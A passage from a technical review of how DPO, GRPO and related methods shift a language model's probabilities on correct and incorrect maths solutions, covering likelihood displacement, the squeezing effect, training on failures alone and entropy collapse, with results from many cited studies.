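If 72 always beats 144, the difference in score is infinite and the right-hand side is zero for every $\beta$, so the rejected solution's probability goes to zero however strong the penalty is. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, credit Azar and colleagues with observing that DPO can overfit badly when preferences are certain. $\beta$ still controls how far apart the log-ratios must move to reach a given loss. Reaching a loss of 0.01 requires a gap of 46 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 4.6 when $\beta = 1$. In practice, developers stop long before the limit. Pang and colleagues, for example, trained for at most 5,000 steps per round and picked the best checkpoint on 1,000 held-out problems.

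The limit also does not determine the correct solution's own probability. A policy that gives the correct solution one chance in a billion, and the incorrect one none, has zero loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty, which covers every possible solution, with one that covers only the solutions in the training pairs, and derives the same DPO loss. The new penalty adds up $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, f(t)$ over those solutions, where $t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $f(t) = t\log t$. This $f$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37. If any solution outside the data has at least as high a reward as every solution in the data, the optimum therefore moves probability outside the data and leaves every solution in it, including the chosen one, at no more than 37% of its reference probability. This proves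 that the loss is compatible with such an outcome, but whether training reaches it depends on the network and the optimiser.

### How the rejected solution pulls the chosen one down

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, which changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx c\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

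where $c$ is positive. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the same expressions for the probabilities themselves. Subtracting the second change from the first gives $c\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, so the gap never shrinks. The chosen solution nevertheless loses probability whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For that, the rejected solution must have the longer gradient, and the two gradients must point in similar directions. If the rejected gradient is 1.5 times as long, a cosine above 0.67 between them is enough.

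Both conditions seem to be common in mathematics. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, compared solutions to MATH problems with film reviews and chat replies. The upward push on preferred texts and the downward push on rejected ones opposed each other far more strongly on MATH, and incorrect solutions there had consistently larger gradients than correct ones. Oh and colleagues attribute this opposition to the symbols, intermediate results and stock phrases that both kinds of solution share. The difference in gradient size tends to grow during training, because a token with probability $p$ contributes a gradient roughly proportional to $1-p$, which increases as training pushes the token's probability down.

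Text that the two solutions share affects training differently before and after the point where they diverge. Suppose one solution to the problem about Natalia's clips reads "In May she sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips. Altogether she sold 48 + 24 = 72" and another reads "In May she sold 48 × 2 = 96 clips. Altogether she sold 48 + 96 = 144". The texts are identical up to the first 48, and their contributions to the DPO loss cancel exactly. The later words "clips. Altogether she sold 48 +" also appear in both solutions, but they follow different text. DPO pushes their probability up in the correct solution and down in the incorrect one, even though they aren't part of the mistake. The network represents the two contexts in similar ways, so the two pushes interfere.

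Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the training loss falls. It is benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They produced both kinds with a single prompt and one-word responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39 on average, and the words that gained included "No" and "Never". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose.

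Their explanation starts from the last layer of the network. At each position, the network summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a list, $W_z$, and the token's score is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Training on the pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. Suppose the lists have only two entries, one for negation and one for emphasis, with No = (2, 0), Never = (3, 1) and Yes = (−2, 0). The direction is then (−1, −1), and adding it to $h$ changes the score of "No" by −2, that of "Never" by −4 and that of "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most. The two negative words share most of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other leaves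 a direction that points away from both.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings over all positions, giving $H_w$ for the preferred response and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition on the gradients above, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and can be computed in one pass through the data. The derivation assumes that training can set each embedding freely, so Razin and colleagues tested the score. They sorted general chat data by CHES score, took a set of 512 pairs at each of five levels and ran DPO on each set separately. In all three models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, a higher score meant a larger fall in the probability of the preferred responses, and with the lowest-scoring pairs that probability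 rose. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall, so similarity between hidden embeddings is a better guide to which pairs cause the problem.

### Where the probability goes

When both solutions in a pair lose probability, other outputs must gain it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced some of the gain to a property of softmax that they call the squeezing effect. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of one token reduces that token's score and raises the score of every other token $j$ by $\eta\,\pi_j$, so the tokens that were already most probable get the largest increases. The table shows one step of size 1 on four tokens.

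| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Reducing the probability of the unlikely token D also reduces the probabilities of B and C, and all the lost probability goes to A. If training instead reduces the probability of A, the most likely token, the probability A loses is spread over the others. Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most probable of the other tokens always gains. Tokens like B and C only tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and the rejected token is already unlikely.

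Incorrect solutions from another source tend to contain many tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Solutions that the model generated start out more probable, but repeated training on the same pairs can make those solutions unlikely too.

DPO also pushes the chosen solution up. At the token where the two solutions first differ, the pushes on every token except the chosen and rejected ones cancel, and the chosen token would always gain probability if training could set the scores freely. The squeeze must therefore come from later positions, in contexts that only the rejected solution contains, and reach the chosen solution through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland leave open a detailed analysis of how the upward and downward pushes combine. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the approach to GRPO.

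Ren and Sutherland ran their experiments on chat data, using six models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all became less probable. They then took the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen response and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data, a larger rise than SFT had produced for the chosen responses themselves (from −130 to −90). The model was now assigning much more probability to its top-ranked tokens, whether or not they made a good response.

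Jian and colleagues ran a small arithmetic version of this test. They sampled 500 responses to "11 × 12 = ?" from a model with half a billion parameters and used five correct ones as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected, leaving out the model's most probable response. Here DPO did raise the probability of the chosen responses, but it also raised the probability of the omitted response, which helps if that response gives the correct answer, 132, and hurts otherwise.

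### Why accuracy can rise all the same

Accuracy depends on the total probability of all correct solutions, and the chosen ones make up a tiny part of that total. A 150-token solution with a typical probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 0.00000014. Ten such solutions have a combined probability of less than two in a million, so training could make all ten impossible without any visible direct effect on how often the model solves the problem.

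Accuracy depends mostly on the many correct solutions that nobody sampled. Some have 24 + 48 instead of 48 + 24, and others use a variable for the May sales. If DPO makes the model less likely to double a number it should halve, all of these solutions can gain probability while the ten wordings in the training data lose it. Test accuracy is also measured on different problems, which the log-probabilities of the training solutions don't cover.

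Sun and colleagues report the same combination in a newer model, Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The chosen solutions lost probability throughout DPO, but the model's average score on five tests still rose from 35.0% to 41.0%.

When the chosen solution loses probability, training is not heading for the optimum of the previous section, where every correct solution to a problem gains by the same factor. This hurts accuracy when the lost probability goes to wrong answers. The squeezing effect moves probability towards what the model already favours, so a model that is usually right should become more accurate and one that is usually wrong should become less accurate. The results from Pang and colleagues fit this prediction, since plain DPO helped on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, where the model started above 50%, and failed on MATH, where it started at 12.5%. The results from Jian and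 colleagues also fit. On GSM8K, SFT raised a half-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.3% to 44.3%, and DPO then lowered it to 35.4%. A one-billion-parameter Llama model, which SFT had brought to 50.5%, lost only about a point with DPO.

The pattern is suggestive at best. Pang and colleagues scored answers from greedy decoding, which squeezing alone cannot change because the most likely token stays the same. Oh and colleagues also found an exception in which DPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME problems from 6.6% to 9.6%, although the model fails at most of them. Of these mathematics experiments, only the multiplication test tracked which right or wrong answers gained the lost probability.

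Longer training can also make a model worse. Oh and colleagues trained with a simpler loss that rewards correct solutions and penalises incorrect ones without pairing them. The log-probabilities of both correct and incorrect solutions kept falling, and after about 14,000 steps accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply. Pipano and colleagues saw a similar decline with DPO on summaries of online posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of cases after one pass over the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

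### Repairs and their evidence

The simplest fix is the likelihood term, which raises the chosen solution's probability with a force that does not weaken when the gap is already wide. It looks essential in the results on Llama-2, but not in later ones. Oh and colleagues trained three newer models on eight solutions per MATH training problem, tuned each method's settings, and averaged accuracy over seven sets of mathematics problems. In the table, DPOP is a variant of DPO that adds a penalty when the chosen solution falls below its reference probability, and FPA is Oh and colleagues' own method.

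| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 43.6% | 29.6% |
| SFT | 40.8% | 45.7% | 29.0% |
| DPO | 47.9% | 45.6% | 29.7% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 45.3% | 45.7% | 29.5% |
| DPOP | 44.9% | 47.2% | 25.0% |
| FPA | 51.8% | 49.4% | 30.9% |

The likelihood term made DPO worse on the first model and hardly mattered on the other two. Even on the first model, the term helped on GSM8K (88.6% against 85.1% without it) but hurt on MATH-500 (64.7% against 69.4%). Pang and colleagues limited their claim to solutions that the model wrote, but that cannot explain the difference, because the models wrote these solutions too. Keeping the chosen solutions likely evidently does not guarantee better accuracy, which is what one would expect if they make up so little of the success probability.

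Another approach is to filter the training pairs. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusals more than adding a likelihood term did. It is unclear whether this carries over to mathematics. Two refusals differ in ways that hardly matter, so dropping the pair loses little. A correct and an incorrect solution that differ in only one step may also have a high CHES score, but they show where the mistake is more precisely than other pairs do. Methods that train on single steps look for such pairs.

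Ren and Sutherland changed the stage before DPO instead. They ran SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that DPO would no longer lower the probability of text that was already unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary pipeline, with ChatGPT as judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. The gain was on chat data, and the method should help less when the rejected solutions come from the model itself.

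Other researchers have changed the objective. IPO, which sets a finite target for the gap, is one attempt, but its loss still depends on the gap alone, and Sun and colleagues found that the chosen solutions lose probability under IPO too. Their own method, BPO, replaces the difference in the DPO loss with the smaller of two quantities:

$$\min\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w),\; -\alpha\beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)$$

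Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the rejected solution has to fall relative to the rise of the chosen one. Log-ratios of −5 and −15, which give the same DPO loss as 3 and −7, now give a negative value, and the update acts only on the chosen solution until its term is no longer the smaller one. Whenever the minimum is positive, the chosen solution must be above its reference probability. Sun and colleagues state this as a theorem, though it follows directly from taking a minimum. It does not guarantee that training will make the minimum positive, but training did so in their experiments.

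With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, BPO scored 46.7% on average, against 41.0% for DPO, 43.1% for IPO and 44.9% for DPOP. Much of the lead over DPO comes from AIME 2024, where BPO scored 30.0% and DPO 6.7%, a difference of seven questions out of thirty. Without that test, BPO averages 50.8% and DPO 49.6%. The results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are more convincing, because BPO beat DPO on all five tests, with an average of 28.9% against 18.8%.

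Pipano and colleagues change the penalty that DPO is derived from. They prove that a penalty can rule out the kind of optimum they found for DPO only if $f$ has its minimum at $t = 1$ or above, and they choose $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, whose minimum is at exactly 1. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, divides each $\beta\rho(y)$ by the ratio $t$ for that solution. When $\beta = 0.1$, a rejected solution at a tenth of its reference probability then adds 2.3 to the bracket, compared with 0.23 in DPO, so the push to lower its probability further weakens much sooner. Chosen summaries still lost probability, but less than with DPO. After four passes over the data, the judge preferred the SquaredPO model's summaries to the original model's in 51.0% of cases, while the rate for DPO had fallen to 34.7%. They did not test the method on mathematics, and they proved their condition on $f$ necessary but not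 sufficient.

Two further proposals work on the gradients. Jian and colleagues combine DPO with an SFT objective and a penalty that applies when the rejected solution has the larger gradient, which is when the chosen solution's probability can fall. Their method reached 49.3% and 54.4% on GSM8K with the two small models that plain DPO had made worse. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same effect. It changes the optimiser, on the theory that updates that lower a solution's probability grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply.

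FPA, which did best in the table, dispenses with pairs. Oh and colleagues weight each solution's update by the probability they expect the solution to have later in training, which they estimate by extending the change so far:

$$\hat\pi \propto \pi_\theta^{\,1+\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a token whose probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 counts as if it had already fallen to about 0.1. Incorrect solutions therefore lose their influence early as their probability falls, before they can lower the probability of wording they share with correct solutions. The log-probabilities of correct solutions stayed roughly level, and training remained stable long after it had collapsed with the simpler loss. When Oh and colleagues applied the new weights only to incorrect solutions, the Qwen3 model averaged 47.9%, compared with 46.3% for the simpler loss. When they applied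 the weights only to correct solutions, training collapsed and the average fell to 18.6%.

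## What correct and incorrect examples each contribute

DPO always trains on both members of a pair, so it is hard to tell which one the model learned from. Reinforcement learning with checked answers makes this easier to test, because each solution enters the update with its own reward. A developer can sample solutions as usual, then update the model on only the correct ones or only the incorrect ones to see what it learns from each.

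### Training on successes or failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They sampled eight solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems and gave a reward of +1 for each correct solution and −1 for each incorrect one. One run updated the model only on correct solutions and another only on incorrect ones. For comparison, they ran GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a second network. They then drew 256 solutions to every test problem, enough to estimate pass@k for any $k$ up to 256. In the table, AMC23 is an American contest from 2023, and all figures are percentages.

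| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
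| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

The model that never trained on a correct solution gained 12.5 points in single-attempt accuracy on MATH, nearly as much as with GRPO. Its pass@k was at least as high as the untrained model's at every $k$ on all three tests. At $k = 256$, however, the two tied on MATH and AMC23, and its lead on AIME 2025 was only two questions out of thirty.

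Training on correct solutions alone gave the best pass@1 on both contests but made the model's solutions less varied. On MATH, this model already trailed the untrained one at four attempts (81.6% against 83.7%), and the gap grew to 5.7 points at 256 attempts.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length in a "thinking" mode. They trained and tested it with that mode off, so they knew it was capable of more than it was showing. Training on incorrect solutions brought it to 94.0% on MATH with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, about the same as GRPO (93.9% and 98.2%) and the untrained model with thinking on (94.5% and 97.8%). Training on correct solutions did not improve the model, and it clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. Rewarding successes apparently reinforced the short answers the model was already giving.

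### Where the freed probability goes

It may seem odd that a model can improve without ever training on a right answer. But the probability that a penalty takes from one token goes to others, as in the squeezing effect. Let $\pi_v$ be the probability of token $v$ at some position and $y$ the token that the model sampled there. Zhu and colleagues show that a penalty changes the tokens' scores in proportion to

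$$\Delta z_y = -\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = \pi_v\,\pi_y \quad (v \neq y)$$

A reward has the same effect with the signs reversed.

Suppose the model is finding the May sales in the problem about Natalia's clips, and each of its options is a single token. It doubles 48 with probability 0.5, which is wrong. It divides 48 by 2 with probability 0.3 and multiplies it by one half with probability 0.2, both of which are right. If the model samples the doubling and training penalises it with a step of size 1, the scores for doubling, dividing and multiplying by one half change by −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. If the model samples the division and training rewards it, the scores change by −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06.

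| Continuation | Before | After penalising "double" | After rewarding "divide by 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Divide by 2 (right) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Multiply by one half (right) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The penalty raises both correct continuations, while the reward raises the one the model happened to sample and lowers the other, even though the other is just as good. In their actual training, Zhu and colleagues also divide by the token's probability at sampling time, which makes the steps larger but does not change their direction at first.

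The penalty carries no information about which alternative is right. It redistributes the freed probability among the alternatives, giving more to those that were already more likely. If the 0.3 had belonged to another mistake, such as copying 48 unchanged, that mistake would have gained the most. Further penalties can correct this, because the model will sample the new mistake and training will penalise it too, but only if a correct continuation is already fairly likely. Both models in the experiment come from the Qwen family, which is known for strong mathematics, and Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation. With a weaker model, the penalty might only replace one error with another.

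The factor $1-\pi_y$ limits the damage to text that isn't part of the mistake. Penalizing a wrong solution barely changes the probability of a token that the model writes with probability 0.99, so the model mostly retains the solution's grammar and routine arithmetic.

### The same on average

In theory, the two kinds of training should hardly differ. Rewarding correct solutions climbs the success probability $p$. Penalising incorrect ones lowers the probability of failure, $1-p$, and

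$$-\nabla(1-p) = \nabla p$$

so the updates are identical once one averages over everything the policy could write. The gap between the two runs must come from the use of samples, or from details that this average leaves out, such as clipping and the division of each solution's update by its length.

Sampling probably matters most on problems that the model has already mastered. When the model always solves a problem ($p = 1$), the average update is zero for both methods. Training on incorrect solutions only leaves the model unchanged, because there are none to penalise. Training on correct solutions only still reinforces whichever eight it sampled, and the next batch then contains more solutions like them.

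Measurements by Zhu and colleagues fit this account. They tracked token entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens, on the test problems. Entropy fell quickly in the correct-only run and stayed near its starting level in the incorrect-only run. With GRPO, which skips groups in which every solution is correct, entropy was between the two.

### How likelier solutions crowd out the rest

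Even without sampling noise, training on a 0/1 reward favours the correct solutions that were most likely at the start. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) starts from the fact that a policy that always writes the same correct solution and one that spreads its probability over a hundred correct solutions both earn a reward of 1 every time. The path of training determines which policy results.

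For two correct approaches $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a problem, they show that one GRPO update with $K$ samples changes the log of their odds by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\,A^{+}K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)$$

on average, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A^+$ the advantage of a correct solution. The likelier approach appears in more samples, so it collects more reward and becomes likelier still. An approach with a probability far below $1/K$ is usually missing from the group, and it then tends to lose probability to the approaches that did turn up.

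This is quite different from the optimum under a KL penalty, which leaves the odds between correct solutions unchanged. In the earlier version of the clips problem, the model adds 48 and 24 with probability 0.15, multiplies 48 by 1.5 with probability 0.05, and otherwise fails. We can treat each of the three outcomes as one table entry with its own score, and follow the exact gradient of $p$ in tiny steps.

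| Success probability | Adding, gradient | Multiplying, gradient | Adding, KL optimum | Multiplying, KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (start) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.965 | 0.025 | 0.743 | 0.248 |

When the model succeeds 90% of the time, the ratio between the two methods' probabilities has grown from 3:1 to about 12:1. At 99%, multiplying is less likely than it was at the start. Rejecting errors avoids the extra narrowing that comes from rewarding a few samples, but it doesn't remove this drift, because its average gradient is the same. In the one-step example above, the odds between the two correct continuations rose from 1.5 to 1.58. A KL penalty would counteract the drift, but Zhu and colleagues note that developers of reasoning models often make it very small or leave it out, and Lochab and colleagues train without one.

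A test of the mechanism used an artificial policy with a short list of possible outputs, three of them correct. Probability concentrated on the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all outputs started out equally likely, probability still concentrated on one correct output, but which one was random.

Their remedy, UCPO, keeps the total advantage of the correct solutions in a group but gives more of it to the less likely ones. A parameter $\tau$ sets how much more. With $\tau = 0.5$ and two correct solutions, one three times as likely as the other, the more likely solution receives 37.5% of the total and the less likely one receives 62.5%. GRPO would give 50% to each.

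On three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, UCPO raised average pass@64 over five tests by 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 points compared with GRPO. Pass@1 fell by 2.0 points on the smallest model and hardly changed on the other two. Lochab and colleagues also measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that did not occur in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. For one of the models, the average share rose from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.215 with UCPO. The gains in pass@64 therefore seem to come with real differences in the solutions' working.

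### When one method takes over

Developers should worry more about a model losing solution methods than about it losing varied wording, since two solutions can differ in wording and still use the same method. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define two solutions as belonging to the same strategy if the gradients of their log-probabilities have a positive dot product, so that rewarding one also raises the probability of the other, and if both respond in nearly the same way to updates on every other solution examined. They had a language model sort correct solutions to MATH-500 problems by method. Pairs with the same method had much larger dot products than pairs with different methods, which were often close to zero or negative. Rewarding one method may therefore fail to raise the probability of another, or even lower it.

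Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of solutions, GRPO and two of its variants put nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. In several of their runs, accuracy improved and then dropped abruptly. They explain this with a second theorem, which sets a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy, so accuracy must eventually fall if the model keeps narrowing its strategies.

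That second step is less convincing. The minimum holds only up to an unspecified constant, and it is hard to see why a model with one reliable method for each problem should fail. Huang and colleagues expect some runs to escape, and their argument does not cover tests with only a few possible answers, such as multiple choice.

They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent concentration. This is consistent with the result that the KL optimum preserves relative odds, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Suppose one method succeeds in 90% of attempts and another in 80%. The theorem on concentration assumes that each method's success rate is fixed, so training can only choose between methods. With $\beta = 0.01$, the optimum then multiplies the odds in favour of the better method by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If training can also make the solutions within each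 method more reliable, the KL optimum raises the probability of correct solutions from both methods, and the odds between the methods shift by no more than a factor of 0.9/0.8. Real training presumably lies between these cases.

Discouraging the collapse onto one method improved accuracy. Before training, Huang and colleagues had another model write four short method hints for each problem. They sampled solutions under each hint and added a penalty when the correct solutions for one hint gained probability faster than those for the others. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on AIME 2026 with this method and 43.3% with GRPO. With the hints but no penalty, it also scored 43.3%, so the extra information in the hints does not explain the gain. AIME 2026 has only thirty questions, but the method also beat GRPO on AIME 2025 (48.3% against 40.0%) and MATH-500 (86.8% against 81.6%).

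### Entropy as a gauge of variety

Most researchers watch for lost variety through token entropy. At one position it equals

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_v \log \pi_v$$

which is zero when the model is certain and 1.03 for the three continuations in the clips example before any update. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a monotonic relation in which lower entropy goes with better performance, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports. If that holds throughout training, a model buys accuracy with variety and has little left to spend once its entropy nears zero.

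The mechanism behind the fall is fairly simple. For a small change $\Delta z_v$ in the scores,

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi_v,\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

with the covariance taken over the model's next-token distribution. Entropy falls when the tokens that gain score are the ones that were already likely. According to Lochab and colleagues, Cui and colleagues attribute the collapse to exactly such a link, a positive covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. A model that is usually right will show it, since its likely tokens tend to be the ones that earn rewards.

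*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) measured entropy changes token by token and found that, under GRPO, updates that lower entropy consistently outweighed those that raise it, especially early in training. Loosening the upper clipping limit helps because the usual limit blocks many updates that would raise entropy.

Low entropy itself probably does not cause high accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model only on incorrect examples, pass@1 rose by 12.5 points while entropy stayed near its starting level, so accuracy can improve without a matching fall in entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports experiments with random rewards, for which the formula of Cui and colleagues predicts constant entropy. The measured entropy changed, however, and how it changed depended on clipping.

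Other work points to drawbacks of low entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that entropy collapsed more severely under GRPO after longer SFT. The rate at which the model produced correct solutions fell much more than the number of problems it could solve at all.

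An entropy bonus in the objective, an obvious response, lowers the probability of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones, however absurd. A penalty on an error at least follows the model's own ranking of the alternatives. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a plain bonus often made entropy explode and the text incoherent. Methods that held entropy at a moderate level avoided this but still scored well below the method proposed there. Higher entropy also doesn't guarantee more varied solutions, because a model can be uncertain about its wording at every step and still follow the same plan each time. In experiments by Lochab and colleagues, adding an entropy bonus made correct solutions less varied than under GRPO (0.154 against 0.182 on their measure).

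### When penalties destabilise training

Zhu and colleagues found that training on incorrect solutions alone makes the model worse after some hundreds of updates. Their combined method, which gives correct solutions a weight of one tenth, did not have this problem. In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trace such failures to the combination of whether training rewards or penalises a token and how likely the model was to produce it.

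Their dividing line is the sum of squared probabilities, $C = \sum_v \pi_v^2$, which is 0.38 in the clips example. The token with probability 0.5 is above it and the other two are below. The next table shows how one step of size 1 changes the entropy from its initial 1.03.

| Probability of the sampled token | Entropy after a reward | Entropy after a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
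| 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.99 |

Rewarding likely tokens or penalizing unlikely ones concentrates the model's output distribution, while rewarding unlikely tokens or penalizing likely ones spreads it out. The common summary that rewards reduce variety and penalties preserve it is therefore true only of likely tokens, though these make up most of what a model writes.

YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on competition problems, keeping only one or two of four kinds of update at a time: rewards for likely tokens, rewards for unlikely tokens, and penalties for each. Rewarding only likely tokens was stable but soon stopped helping. Rewarding only unlikely tokens, or penalising only likely ones, made the text increasingly random. Penalising only unlikely tokens helped at first but then led to confident, repetitive output. With both kinds of penalty and no rewards, the model learned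 quickly and later collapsed, which agrees with what Zhu and colleagues saw. With both kinds of reward and no penalties, it did as well as DAPO, which uses all four kinds of update.

They turned this last finding into a method, WAPO, which runs GRPO-style training but skips every solution with a negative advantage. On a set of competition problems, SmolLM3-3B reached a pass@16 of 81.0%, the same as with a standard method that also uses incorrect solutions. Training on successes alone therefore did not reduce the variety of the model's solutions relative to that method, which at first seems to conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues.

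The likely reason is that WAPO still subtracts the group's mean reward. A correct solution to a problem with success probability $p$ has a weight of about $1-p$, so problems the model already solves reliably have little effect on training. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, every correct solution counted fully, even when all eight solutions to a problem were correct. YSS and colleagues also ran that version, and it levelled off at a lower accuracy than WAPO. Incorrect solutions still contribute to WAPO by lowering the group's mean reward.

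The evidence for dropping the penalties is far from conclusive. WAPO's clearest advantages were on questions that require searching for documents. In mathematics it mostly matched the other methods. When YSS and colleagues tested the trained Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, WAPO's single-attempt accuracy was more than six points below GRPO's 45.1%. With 32 attempts, WAPO scored higher, at 76.7% compared with 70.0% for GRPO.

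### Different roles in DPO and PPO

What correct and incorrect examples each contribute also depends on whether the examples change during training. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked at regular intervals which part of the loss was moving the model towards the responses it gives at the end of training. For each part, they calculated the dot product between its gradient and the gradient of the probability of those final responses.

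In DPO, the preferred responses had the most influence at first, and the rejected responses worked against them. The rejected responses became the stronger influence at around step 3,500, and by about step 5,500 the preferred ones were working against them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model begins to overfit the fixed set of preferred responses, while the rejected ones keep steering it through the squeezing effect. In PPO, which draws fresh samples, rewarded text set the model's direction throughout, while penalised text kept it from settling on that direction too early.

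A part of the loss can be useful even when it pulls the model away from the final responses. When Wang and colleagues left out the rejected responses for the first 3,000 steps of DPO, or the preferred ones after step 6,000, the model did worse or training became unstable. The main experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and general chat data, where "preferred" is a matter of taste, so the step numbers are not a reliable guide to training on checked answers. The PPO result, however, resembles what Zhu and colleagues found in mathematics.

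### Errors worth learning from

An incorrect solution may contain one subtle error or go badly wrong in the second line, and the answer check treats both the same. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn more from convincing wrong solutions. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to produce such solutions, giving the highest reward for wrong answers with tidy formatting and coherent reasoning. A network trained to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones scored how convincing each solution was.

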